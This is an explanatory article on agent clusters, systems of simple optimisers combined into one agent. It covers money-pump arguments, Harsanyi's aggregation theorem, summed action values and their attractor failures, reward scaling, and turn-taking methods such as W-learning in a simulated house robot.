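# Agent clusters: how simple optimisers can be combined into something that acts like one agent

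## Simple agents, clusters and the question they raise

An agent cluster is a system of several simple agents that together behave like one agent. Each simple agent pursues a single elementary goal, and a combination rule turns these goals into one course of behaviour. The usual example is a person, who may want to finish some work, eat lunch and avoid a colleague all at once, but can walk down only one corridor. Firms, markets and robots that run several control programs at once raise the same question of how several goals can produce a single stream of actions.

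The name comes from "Vague Thoughts and Questions about Agent Structures", a short post from August 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to give AI systems the goals that people intend. The post raises two questions: whether such a cluster can be coherent, and whether it can come close to a goal more complicated than anything it could represent explicitly. Both questions use terms from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes.

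### Preferences, utilities and action values

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1. The numbers record preferences, not pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once thought utility measured pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use only rankings. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, made the sizes of the numbers meaningful again, but derived them from the agent's preferences.

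The expected utility of a risky option X is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, or the sum of u(*o*) × p(*o*) over all outcomes, where p(*o*) is the probability that X leads to outcome *o*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines expected utility theory as the claim that some function u exists for which an agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as large as Y's. With the utilities above, a coin toss between tea and water has an expected utility of 2, so an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between the toss and a sure cup of coffee.

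For an agent that acts over time, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. A thermostat's policy, for example, might be to switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. An action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. If a delivery robot with a nearly flat battery expects to make nine more deliveries today by recharging first and two by setting off at once, then the action value of recharging is nine and that of setting off is two.

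Preferences are complete when every pair of options is either ranked or counted as equally good, as all three drinks are for the tea drinker. They are incomplete when some pairs are neither ranked nor counted as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. If she thought the two equally bad, the smallest extra consideration on one side would settle the matter, but without a ranking she can add a small consideration and still be unable to say which she prefers. Some gaps close once the person thinks harder or learns more. She could close others in several different ways, and some may never close because she cannot compare the options on one scale.

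An agent with cyclic preferences prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

### What a circle costs

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, which goes back to Ramsey in 1928. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector has the circle of preferences just described over three stamps, and she will pay 10 cents for any exchange that gets her a stamp she prefers. She has stamp A, and a dealer offers her C for it. She accepts because she prefers C to A. He then offers B for C, and she accepts again. Finally, she accepts his offer of A for B. After three trades she has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and her preferences give her no reason to stop. An agent is exploitable if it would accept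 a series of trades like this that ends in a sure loss.

The pump works only if it makes sense to bundle stamps with money and if she would always pay some sum for an exchange she favours, whatever has happened before.

The collector might also look ahead. Gustafsson grants that this defeats the standard pump, in his version of which she pays only for the last trade. Knowing all three offers in advance, she works backwards. Once she held B, she would pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A minus a fee. She prefers C to that, so she makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C, having paid nothing.

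But the dealer can rearrange his offers. He first asks for a small fee to let her keep A and leave. If she refuses, he will offer B for A, and if she refuses that too, C for A. She would accept the last offer, so the middle one is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between A minus the fee and B, and she prefers A minus the fee as long as the fee is small enough. She pays at once, knowing what is coming, for a stamp she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson argues that foresight moves the loss to the start without removing it, and in this form the argument seems to survive the objection.

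A person can have circular preferences without being confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Between boxes 1 and 2, the only difference she sees is that box 1 has the nicer red ball, so she prefers box 1. Between 2 and 3, only the green ball matters, and it favours 2. Between 3 and 1, only the blue ball matters, and it favours 3. Each comparison is sensible, but together they form a circle. The pattern resembles Condorcet's paradox, in which voters who each have a consistent ranking produce a circular majority. Money pumps matter for clusters because a system may be exploitable even if none of its members is.

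### The post of 2019

*AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists the post under the username loriphos. It came out of an exercise at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summer programme, where attendees had all of 22 August 2019 to write up ideas they had been thinking about. Some forum listings date the post to early on 23 August, probably because of time zones.

loriphos starts from the everyday notion that agents are things that do things, have utility functions and make choices, and finds that it supports no concrete claim about how an agent will behave. Hence the proposal of an "irreducible agent", for which the plainer term is simple agent. A simple agent optimises one very simple utility function in some direct way, perhaps by gradient descent, a procedure that improves a result by repeated small steps in the direction of steepest gain. Offered two actions, it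 always picks the one with the higher utility. loriphos admits that this only points at the idea and that a precise definition is still missing. People who discuss agents in the abstract mostly have this kind in mind, the post continues, and yet human beings do not look like that. They seem to consist, at least in part, of smaller agents whose goals differ and sometimes conflict.

loriphos suggests two ways to combine simple agents into something that still looks like an agent. In the first, a meta-agent switches the members on and off by some criterion, and whichever member is on decides what to do. In the second, each member ranks the available actions by its own utility function, and a voting system picks the action. The two can also be combined by having the meta-agent switch on several members at once and letting only those members vote.

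The choice of rule can change what the cluster does. Suppose the delivery robot has three members, one each for battery charge, parcels delivered and punctuality, and must either dock or set off. The charge member gives docking an action value of 9 and setting off a value of 1. The parcel member gives them 2 and 5, and the punctuality member gives them 3 and 4. A majority vote sends the robot out, two to one. Adding the values makes it dock, by 14 to 10, but someone must first decide that a point counts equally for every member. A switch that gives the charge member control when the battery is low also makes the robot dock. If every member can veto any change, the robot continues what it was already doing. The members are identical in all four cases, so "what the cluster wants" depends on the combination rule.

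loriphos spots a difficulty in the meta-agent version. Suppose the meta-agent, or arbitrator, has a utility function of its own, such as the number of parcels the robot will deliver this year, and switches on whichever member will serve that number best. The robot then has one goal. Its members have become skills that the arbitrator calls on, and the cluster has collapsed into a single agent after all. A possible way out is to give the arbitrator simple rules that do not amount to a utility function, such as "below 20 per cent charge, the charge member decides". A robot with that rule might deliver nearly as many parcels over the year as one that calculated the best plan, although no part of it represents the yearly total. In the terms of the post, it would efficiently approximate a utility function more complex than any it could represent explicitly.

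That hope is the most interesting idea in the post, but loriphos offers no argument that it can come true. Giving the arbitrator a utility function makes the members redundant as agents, but without one, its switching may not make sense overall. For example, a bad threshold could keep sending the robot back and forth between the dock and the door, even if each member acts correctly whenever it is in control.

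The post closes with three questions. The first is whether the meta-agent and the electorate are equivalent, and whether they cover every reasonable cluster. The second is what it should mean for a cluster to be coherent, and how anyone could tell. loriphos tentatively suggests that an electorate might count as coherent if it can satisfy the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet them all for every possible set of voters. The third is whether there are simple conditions on the voters' utility functions under which they can form a coherent agent.

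loriphos claims very little for all this. The title calls the thoughts vague, and a note at the top presents them as a search for the right definitions, with no mathematics yet. The post drew three replies, among them one proposing that each member control particular states and one denying that a person need contain any ideal agent at all.

### Older machines with many parts

The idea is much older than the name. Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed a pattern recogniser built from quasi-independent modules working in parallel, because it would be easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. The modules, called demons, form four levels: data demons store the input, computational demons work on it, cognitive demons weigh the results and each produce a "shriek", and a decision demon selects the loudest. The demons have no goals beyond their task, but selecting the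 loudest shriek is already a combination rule. Minsky (1986), in the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, extended the idea to all of intelligence and set out to build a mind from many small agents, "each mindless by itself", joined in certain special ways. Competing goals are clearest in Brooks (1985), *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*. The robot's lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next wanders about, and the one above heads for distant places that look reachable. The layers pursue their goals at the same time. A higher layer takes over by suppressing the data that flow through a lower one, which keeps running without any information about the layer above. The memo tested this "subsumption architecture" in a detailed simulation, and the journal version (Brooks, 1986) reported that it had steered a real robot around a laboratory. Brooks also remarked that complex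 behaviour may only reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may be ascribed by an observer. He had built a working cluster with no central utility function, but the robot's ability to wander without bumping into things falls far short of showing that its choices are coherent in the decision theorist's sense.

### Five views and what divides them

Later writers have given at least five accounts of what a cluster is.

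- A cluster is one utility maximiser: if nobody can exploit the system, it acts as though it had a single utility function, whatever its insides look like.
- A cluster is a set of specialists taking turns, each in charge of the situations that fall to it.
- A cluster is a committee in which every member has a veto, as in the financial markets that John Wentworth discussed on a podcast, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), where nobody can pump money out of the whole and yet the whole has no single utility function.
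- Composite agents need a theory of their own, one that covers agents built from agents, which may in turn consist of agents.
- Agency lies in the description: whether to treat a thing as one agent, as many or as none is a decision that an observer makes in order to predict it.

These accounts disagree over three questions. The first is when separate choosers produce consistent choices. The stamp collector shows the harm inconsistency can do, but the maximiser and committee views disagree about whether avoiding that harm requires a single utility function. The second is whether the members have reason to merge into one agent. If they could all do better by adopting a shared utility function, clusters might be a stage that capable systems pass through. The third is whether the whole can have a more complex goal than its parts do. The delivery robot with its 20 per cent rule is a possible example,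 but whoever chose the figure may have worked out the yearly total beforehand, in which case the complex goal was the designer's.

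## The view that a cluster is one utility maximiser

A well-made cluster should presumably never lose money by trading in a circle, as the stamp collector did with the dealer, and never turn down an option that all its members prefer. If safety from money pumps requires the cluster to follow expected utility theory (which the committee view denies), then a cluster that meets both conditions must act as though it had a single utility function, which is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. An observer could predict its choices from that sum without knowing whether it makes them by a vote, a switch or an auction.

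### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument comes from welfare economics. By the 1950s, critics had discredited the old idea that social welfare is the sum of everyone's utility, and the economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with any function that suited one's ethical or political values. Harsanyi (1955) revived the idea in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by deriving the sum from assumptions that do not involve addition.

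Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of individuals and a finite set of outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome some probability. Each individual ranks all the lotteries, and so does the group as a whole. There are three assumptions:

- Each individual's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking obeys them too.
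- If every individual finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group, and if some individual also strictly prefers A, the group strictly prefers A. (This is the Pareto condition.)

It follows that the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, with positive weights. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) reports that Harsanyi originally assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. This guarantees a weighted sum, but not positive weights. His proof was incomplete, but others have since given rigorous ones.

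Each lottery gives a list of expected utilities, one for each member. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the list. Now suppose a coin toss decides between two lotteries. Each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries. The group also follows expected utility theory, so its utility for the toss is halfway between its own utilities for the two lotteries. The same reasoning applies to mixtures with other probabilities. The only functions of the list that behave this way are weighted sums of the members' utilities, with fixed weights and perhaps an added constant, which makes no difference to the ranking.

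Take the delivery robot with just two members, one for charge and one for parcels, and four ways its day might go.

| Outcome | Charge member | Parcel member | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the dock | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Makes a long round | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Makes a short round | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Gets stranded at once with a flat battery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the cluster is indifferent between docking for certain and a coin toss between the long round and getting stranded. If docking is worth 10 to it and getting stranded 0, the long round must be worth 20. The assumptions then determine the value of the short round. A coin toss between the short round and getting stranded gives each member an expected utility of 3. A lottery with a 30 per cent chance of docking, a 30 per cent chance of the long round and a 40 per cent chance of getting stranded also gives each member 3. Both members are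 indifferent between these gambles, so the cluster must be too. The three-way lottery is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 to the cluster, so the short round is worth 18. This equals 6 + 2 × 6, which means the cluster counts parcel utility double.

A designer who likes compromises might give the short round 25 instead. The cluster would then prefer the coin toss to the three-way lottery, although both members are indifferent between them. The main strength of the view is that anyone who proposes a combination rule other than a weighted sum has to say which assumption it breaks and why that is acceptable.

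Much of the debate over the theorem in ethics does not affect clusters. Greaves describes a long dispute over whether utilities derived from choices among lotteries measure well-being, as utilitarians need them to. A simple agent has a utility function by definition, and that function does not have to measure anything else. It matters more that all the members use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems fail to extend from risk, where the probabilities are given, to uncertainty, where members may hold different beliefs.

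### The coin flip

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay on what utility function to give an AI that should serve everybody, argues that anyone who wants to add a term for equality should probably give up the term rather than the axioms. But critics had disputed one of the axioms for decades. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967.

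Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to the group. An agent that satisfies this axiom and prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers any gamble that might yield p to the same gamble with q in its place. In his example, which Epstein and Segal retell, a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. It gives the two people equal weight, so it is indifferent between A having the good and B having it. By independence, a toss between these two outcomes is exactly as good as either of them. Adding up the utilities gives the same result, since giving the good to A is worth 1 + 0 and the toss is worth ½ + ½. Yet many people think the toss is better, because it gives B a chance. Unequal weights do not help, because the value of the toss then lies between the values of the two outcomes, so a weighted sum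 can never rank the toss above both.

According to Epstein and Segal, Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do not make an allocation fairer. He added that even if randomness did have moral value, nobody would need to create it, because accidents of birth and life history already supply plenty. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Another problem is that the government could go on tossing the coin for ever. Once the coin has landed in A's favour, the government again has to choose between giving A the good and tossing a coin, and whatever made the toss attractive before seems to make it attractive now.

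Epstein and Segal answer that a group can avoid this if it takes into account that it has already tossed a coin. They replace independence for the group with weaker assumptions, and add a preference for randomising between options the group ranks equally when members disagree about them. This gives a quadratic function, which can multiply members' utilities together as well as add them.

One of their examples has two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, the first unit of money 2 and the second 1 more, and the group maximises the product of the two people's utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. If the group recalculates the product after the toss, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving the loser all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the group breaks its plan.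 To keep to it, the group must add to each person's utility what that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser. Then the plan scores 14 × 14 = 196 and the alternative 12 × 15 = 180.

So a group can carry out its plans without maximising a weighted sum, but its choices then depend on things that could have happened but did not. That may be acceptable for a society whose members have a claim to a fair chance. It is harder to see why a robot's charge member should have such a claim, so Harsanyi's position seems fairly secure for clusters of simple machines.

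### Adding up action values

The theorem doesn't show how to build a cluster, but *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposes a method for systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. Each member has its own reward function and does its own learning. At every step, each member reports an action value for each available action, and an arbitrator adds up the members' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Members report values rather than just recommend an action because a recommendation leaves out how much the member stands to lose. In the earlier example, a majority vote sent the delivery robot out with a low battery, while adding the values kept it at the dock.

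Splitting up a problem can make it far smaller. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a bunny on a grid of 25 squares that has to find food and avoid a wolf. A single learner has to deal with every combination of three positions, which gives 25³, or 15,625, states. If one member handles the food and another the wolf, each deals with only two positions, which gives 25², or 625, states.

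Dividing a learner into members may also make the values easier to learn. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to predict the value of positions in a fruit-collecting game, with 1,000 examples each. In theory, an undivided learner's values led to much better play than the sum of the values from separate members, each responsible for one fruit. But the networks learned the sum more easily, and learned faster still when they predicted each member's value separately.

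Under the right conditions, splitting an agent into a cluster doesn't make its choices worse. Suppose the cluster's reward at each step is the sum of its members' rewards. Then, under any policy, the cluster's expected total reward equals the sum of its members' expected totals, because all of these rewards come from the same sequence of events. So if each member reports values for the policy that the cluster actually follows, the arbitrator's sum is the correct value for the whole cluster, although no member has calculated it. Picking the action with the largest sum then improves the policy or leaves it as good as it was. The members learn new values for the resulting policy, and the process repeats. It stops only when no change of action in any state would raise the total, at which point the policy is optimal.

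Everything depends on which future the members evaluate. In the learning method called Sarsa, a member that has just seen the cluster take action a in state s waits to see the next state, s′, and the next action, a′. It then moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the member's own reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next action is the arbitrator's choice, so over time the member learns what it can expect with the arbitrator in charge.

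In Q-learning, the member moves its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, b),

where the maximum is over all actions b that the cluster could take next. This works well for an agent on its own, because it will be free to take its best action when the time comes. A member of a cluster may be overruled. Russell and Zimdars found that the cluster reaches a globally optimal policy if its members use Sarsa but not if each uses Q-learning for itself. Simpkins and Isbell point out that GM-Sarsa, which Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard developed in the same year, is an equivalent method ("GM" stands for "greatest mass").

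### Waiting for ever

Laroche and colleagues show how bad the failure can be with a two-member example. In the starting state, the cluster can achieve the first member's goal, achieve the second's, or wait. Achieving either goal ends the episode. Let each goal be worth 1 to its own member and nothing to the other, and let the discount factor be 0.9.

If the cluster achieves either member's goal, that member gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the sum is 1. If the cluster waits, each member expects its own goal to be achieved one step later, which is worth 0.9 to it now. The arbitrator adds the two values, gets 1.8, and waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the cluster keeps waiting forever.

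Both members have an accurate model of the world, except that each expects to be in charge next time, and they cannot both be right. If they agreed that the cluster would pursue the first member's goal after one step of waiting, their values for waiting would be 0.9 and 0, and the arbitrator would act at once.

For rewards r₁ and r₂, the cluster waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. With equal rewards, this happens when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. With rewards of 3 and 1, γ must be above 0.75. The case resembles Buridan's ass, which starves between food and water because it cannot choose. Choosing at random would save the donkey but doesn't help the cluster, because the arbitrator has no tie to break and calculates that waiting is the best option.

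Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. Their general condition for a state x is

maxₐ Σⱼ wⱼ Qⱼ(x, a) < γ Σⱼ wⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(x, a),

where Qⱼ holds the values of member j, which expects to get its own way, and wⱼ is that member's weight. On the left is the most that any single action offers the whole cluster. On the right is what the members would expect in total if each could have its favourite action one step later. When the right side is larger, the cluster would rather stay where it is than do anything useful.

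Attractors can occur even without a "wait" action. Laroche and colleagues put an agent against a wall with three fruits around it, each two steps away, so that a step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking into the wall has a summed value of 3γ² = 2.43, while stepping towards a fruit has γ + 2γ³, or about 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. A cluster can also wander within a group of similar states and never finish a task.

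Attractors cannot occur if no action is ever worse for any member than losing a turn, as in scheduling jobs where work on one does not set back another. They also cannot occur when every move has a predictable result and can be undone, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions to move in, the limit is one third, which makes the agent very short-sighted. Even without attractors, the cluster may do worse than it could.

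### What members should expect

Laroche and colleagues distinguish three ways for members to plan. An egocentric member assumes it will choose all later actions itself, as in Q-learning. An agnostic member assumes later actions will be random. An empathic member assumes the arbitrator will keep picking the action with the largest sum.

Agnostic members all evaluate the same future, so their sum contains no contradiction and produces no attractors. But they are too cautious, like someone who refuses to cross a bridge because they expect to take random steps on it. Empathic members avoid both attractors and excessive caution. Laroche and colleagues prove that if each empathic member can observe the whole state, the summed values satisfy the equation for an optimal policy. The proof no longer works if each member observes only its own part of the problem, because each member then has to guess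 what the arbitrator will do. This is a drawback, since small partial views were much of the reason for splitting up the problem.

They tested all three in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man, with one member for each of 75 possible fruit positions. The agent gains 1 point per fruit and loses 10 when either of two ghosts touches it. With egocentric members and a discount factor of 0.9, it went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there, moving only when a ghost came too close. It did barely better than a simple undivided learner. Agnostic members did better but rarely finished the fruit, because they avoided even distant ghosts. Empathic members came close to the best possible play, despite having only partial views and no guarantee.

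Egocentric members did just as well once the discount factor was down to 0.4, and they finished games about 20 turns sooner. But they were short-sighted, and when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, they could no longer detect distant fruit because its discounted value was too small. Empathic members performed better even with 100 times the noise variance.

The best-known success of these methods is the Hybrid Reward Architecture, which Harm van Seijen and colleagues used in 2017 to beat Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest Atari games. They divided the game into hundreds of subtasks, trained on them in parallel and combined the resulting values. Laroche and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on that system, cite it as proof that splitting a task can make an otherwise intractable problem solvable. But it gives little support for egocentric members, because the members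 that played Ms. Pac-Man were agnostic.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues examined a version of the architecture in which each member runs its own Q-learning. They warn that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad, however long the training lasts. In their Cliffworld, a small grid with treasure, gold, a monster and cliffs, the agent reached the square just below the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The treasure member's value for hitting the wall included the reward for collecting the treasure later. The gold member's value included the reward for fetching the gold, which was possible only if the agent did not end the episode by taking the treasure. When these values were added together, hitting the wall scored higher than going for either reward.

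Juozapaitis and colleagues also objected that Sarsa's values include the effects of exploration. A learning agent has to try actions that look inferior, in case they turn out well, so the values describe a worse policy than the one the agent follows after training. The researchers wanted values accurate enough to explain the agent's decisions, so they adapted an earlier method for teams of agents. At each update, the method finds the action a⁺ with the largest sum of values in the next state. Each member then moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a⁺), whatever the agent does next.

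This is the same target that empathic members use, but Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that learning converges to it. The usual proof for Q-learning requires each update to bring the estimates closer to the truth on average. Early in training, a member's updates may not do this, because the best action for the cluster keeps changing. They showed that this problem ends after a finite number of updates. Each member's values then converge to its true share of the value of the optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof covers values stored in a table. For neural networks there are only experiments, in which the repaired method learned the best policy in Cliffworld and consistently landed a simulated spacecraft. The version with egocentric members kept getting worse at the landing task.

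### Comparable scales

Even with the right planning method, the arbitrator can add the members' utilities only if they are on comparable scales, which expected utility theory does not provide. Multiplying an agent's utilities by 3 changes none of its choices, so both sets of numbers describe the same agent. But rescaling one member's utilities can change what the cluster chooses. In the table above, with equal weights, the short round wins with 12 points against 10 each for docking and the long round. If the parcel member's utilities are tripled, the long round wins with 30 points, although neither member's preferences have changed.

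Epstein and Segal state that you can multiply everybody's utilities by the same positive number, or add a different constant to each person's, without changing how a plain sum ranks the options, but you can't multiply one person's utilities alone. Greaves makes a similar point about the theorem itself, that a sum that represents the group's ranking on one choice of scales will generally not represent it on another. Once the group has a ranking, Harsanyi's weights solve this problem because they can be worked out from the ranking, as in the robot example. But a designer who is still deciding what the cluster should prefer has no ranking from which to work out the weights.

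If the designer tries to remedy this by rescaling every member's utilities to run from 0 to 10, the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the designer adds a battery fire, which the charge member rates at −90. After rescaling, the difference between a full battery and an empty one falls from 10 points to 1, and the robot begins to neglect its battery even when there is no danger of fire.

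When one team divides a single reward among the members, their values are already on a common scale, and this is the setting where the optimality results hold. Even then, the builders may have to adjust the scales. According to Laroche and colleagues, the Ms. Pac-Man system rescaled its values based on how much was left to eat, because the penalties for ghosts would otherwise have outweighed the last few rewards. Setting the scales is harder when the members have different origins, such as control programs written by separate programmers.

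Simpkins and Isbell tested this with the bunny and the wolf. The food member received 1 for finding food and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf member received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. They scored the bunny separately, with 1 for each step on which it ate, 0 for each on which the wolf caught it, and 0.5 for any other step. They trained one GM-Sarsa cluster on these rewards and another with all the wolf member's rewards multiplied by 10, as a different programmer might have set them. The second cluster settled at a clearly lower score. The larger rewards would not change the wolf member's best policy on its own, but in the sum its values now counted ten times as much against the food member's.

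The experiment used one small world and one change of scale, and the researchers who ran it were proposing an alternative, but the arithmetic gives good reason to expect the same problem elsewhere. Simpkins and Isbell cite an earlier result, based on Arrow's theorem, that with three or more actions no rule can ignore the members' scales and also meet four other reasonable requirements. In their own method, Arbi-Q, the arbitrator learns which member to put in charge instead of adding the members' values.

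## The view that a cluster is a set of specialists taking turns

Adding up action values lets every member influence every decision. The alternative is to put one member in charge of each decision. For example, the fire specialist drives the robot when there is smoke, and another member drives it the rest of the time. A rule for choosing the member in charge then replaces an overall utility function, so nobody has to work out the goals of the cluster as a whole. This is close to what loriphos hoped a meta-agent with simple rules might achieve.

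Taking turns suits goals that are never finished. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) calls the choice among such goals the action selection problem. The goals run in parallel and mostly conflict, and the system can satisfy each only in part. For example, an animal may have to feed while watching for predators.

### The house robot

Humphrys tested several turn-taking rules on a simulated house robot that serves as a wandering security camera, smoke alarm and vacuum cleaner. His doctoral dissertation, Humphrys (1997), *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, describes the simulated world in more detail. The house is a grid of 15 by 15 squares with three entrances and two inner walls, whose positions change every 700 steps. People walk from one entrance to another and drop dirt as they go. At each step there is a 1 in 70 chance that a fire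 breaks out, and it spreads by one square every ten steps. The robot puts out a fire by moving onto it. It can carry ten pieces of dirt before it has to empty its bag at the plug where it recharges. It should follow strangers and keep out of the family's way, but it has to come close to a person to tell whether they are a stranger or family.

The robot senses the direction of the nearest dirt, plug, wall, person and smoke, but not the distance. It also senses whether its bag is full, whether it has identified the person, and whether there is a wall between it and the smoke. These readings make 1.2 million possible states. The robot has no memory, and in each state it can move in one of eight directions or stay still.

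The robot earns 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for arriving at the plug. It loses 1 point for getting in the way of the family, and 0.1 for every step that an unseen stranger is in the house. It also loses 0.1 per step while there is a fire, and another 0.5 if the fire is large. Even this list took some care to write, because under one of Humphrys's earlier reward functions the best policy was to jump in and out of the plug non-stop.

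A single Q-learner trained on these points averaged 6.285 per 100 steps. Humphrys also wrote a program by hand with a strict order of priorities, in which the robot deals with people only if it sees no smoke, and with dirt only if it sees neither smoke nor people. The best version scored 8.612.

The single learner's low score is weak evidence against single learners. As Humphrys points out, nothing could beat Q-learning if the robot could sense everything relevant about the world, stored a separate value for every action in every state, and had unlimited time. But a table of those values would have 10.8 million entries, too many for his computer, and the robot would have to try each one several times. He instead used nine neural networks, one for each action, with only ten hidden units each (the units between a network's inputs and its output). These networks were tiny even compared with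 those Laroche and colleagues used two decades later.

### A switch that learns

Humphrys then tried hierarchical Q-learning, which Long-Ji Lin had proposed in 1993. The robot now has five members, each with a few senses of its own and a reward of 1 for achieving its single goal. The five goals are to pick up dirt, reach the plug, put out fires, keep an identified stranger in view, and stay clear of the family. Each member learns by itself how to get its reward. A switch then learns, from the overall score, which member to put in control in each state.

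This robot scored 13.641, more than twice the single learner's score. Choosing among five sensible suggestions is easier than choosing among nine movements, most of which are pointless at any given moment. The robot also beat the hand-written program by 5 points, and Humphrys takes this to show that no strict order of priorities is best. The robot does better by interleaving its goals, partly satisfying one on the way to another.

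However, the switch has a utility function, the robot's score, so this is the kind of cluster that loriphos feared would collapse into a single agent. Humphrys wanted to do without the score for a different reason. He found that the switch had learned rules such as obeying the dirt member when dirt was visible, and otherwise obeying the plug member if the plug was visible. He argued that the members could have arrived at such rules from their own rewards if they could signal how much a decision affected those rewards.

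### The member with the most to lose

In W-learning, each member sends its preferred action together with a number, W, and a simple gate lets through the action with the highest W. A member's W is what it expects to lose if another member gets its way. Suppose member i wants action aᵢ in state x, but another member wins. Member i then observes its own reward, rᵢ, and the next state, y, and moves its estimate Wᵢ(x) a little towards

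Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(y, b)),

where the maximum is over all actions b. The first term is what the member would have expected if the robot had obeyed it. The bracket is what it got, plus the most it can still hope for from y. If there is a fire nearby and the robot wanders off after dirt, the difference is large for the fire member. If there is no smoke anywhere, the fire member loses nothing by being overruled, and its W stays near zero. It doesn't need to understand the winner's action, or even know that other members exist.

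The winner does not update its own W. A member whose action is chosen loses nothing, so if it kept updating, its W would fall towards zero until another member's W passed it. That member's W would then fall in turn, and the contest would never end. Instead, every W starts at zero or below, and the losers' estimates rise until one of them passes the leader's. Eventually one member has a lead that no other member can close, and Humphrys calls it the owner of that state.

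W measures member i's loss from missing a single turn, because it assumes that member i will be in charge from the next step onwards. The egocentric members described by Laroche and colleagues rely on the same assumption. If the same rival also wins the next ten turns, the true loss may be much greater.

The gate has no score to use, so the sizes of the members' rewards matter. Under hierarchical Q-learning, a member with rewards of 0.1 and 0 would make the same suggestions as one with rewards of 1 and 0. Under W-learning, its losses are ten times smaller, so it wins fewer states. Humphrys adjusted the reward sizes to make members weaker or stronger. He also added three members, which head for open space, follow walls and identify people. He set the eight reward sizes with a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds new combinations from the most successful earlier ones. The best combination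 had rewards of 0.93 for dirt, 0.67 for fire and only 0.01 for the plug. It scored 13.446, slightly less than hierarchical Q-learning.

W-learning stores 1,600 values, while hierarchical Q-learning would need 9.6 million in a full table for a switch with eight members. Humphrys's actual switch had five members and consisted of small neural networks, so he never had to store that table. The memory saving still matters because the members' small tables fill up quickly and need no approximation.

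### Simpler bids and negotiation

An even simpler rule, W=Q, has each member bid the action value of its favourite action. The winner is the member that expects the most, whatever the others stand to lose. Humphrys had reason to think that this would work badly, as in this case with two members and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

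Under W=Q, member 1 wins by 1.1 to 0.9 and chooses action 1, which gives the two members 1.1 in total. Under W-learning, member 2 wins because it would lose 0.9 by giving way, while member 1 would lose only 0.1. Member 1 makes a small detour, which allows member 2 to reach its goal and raises the total to 1.9.

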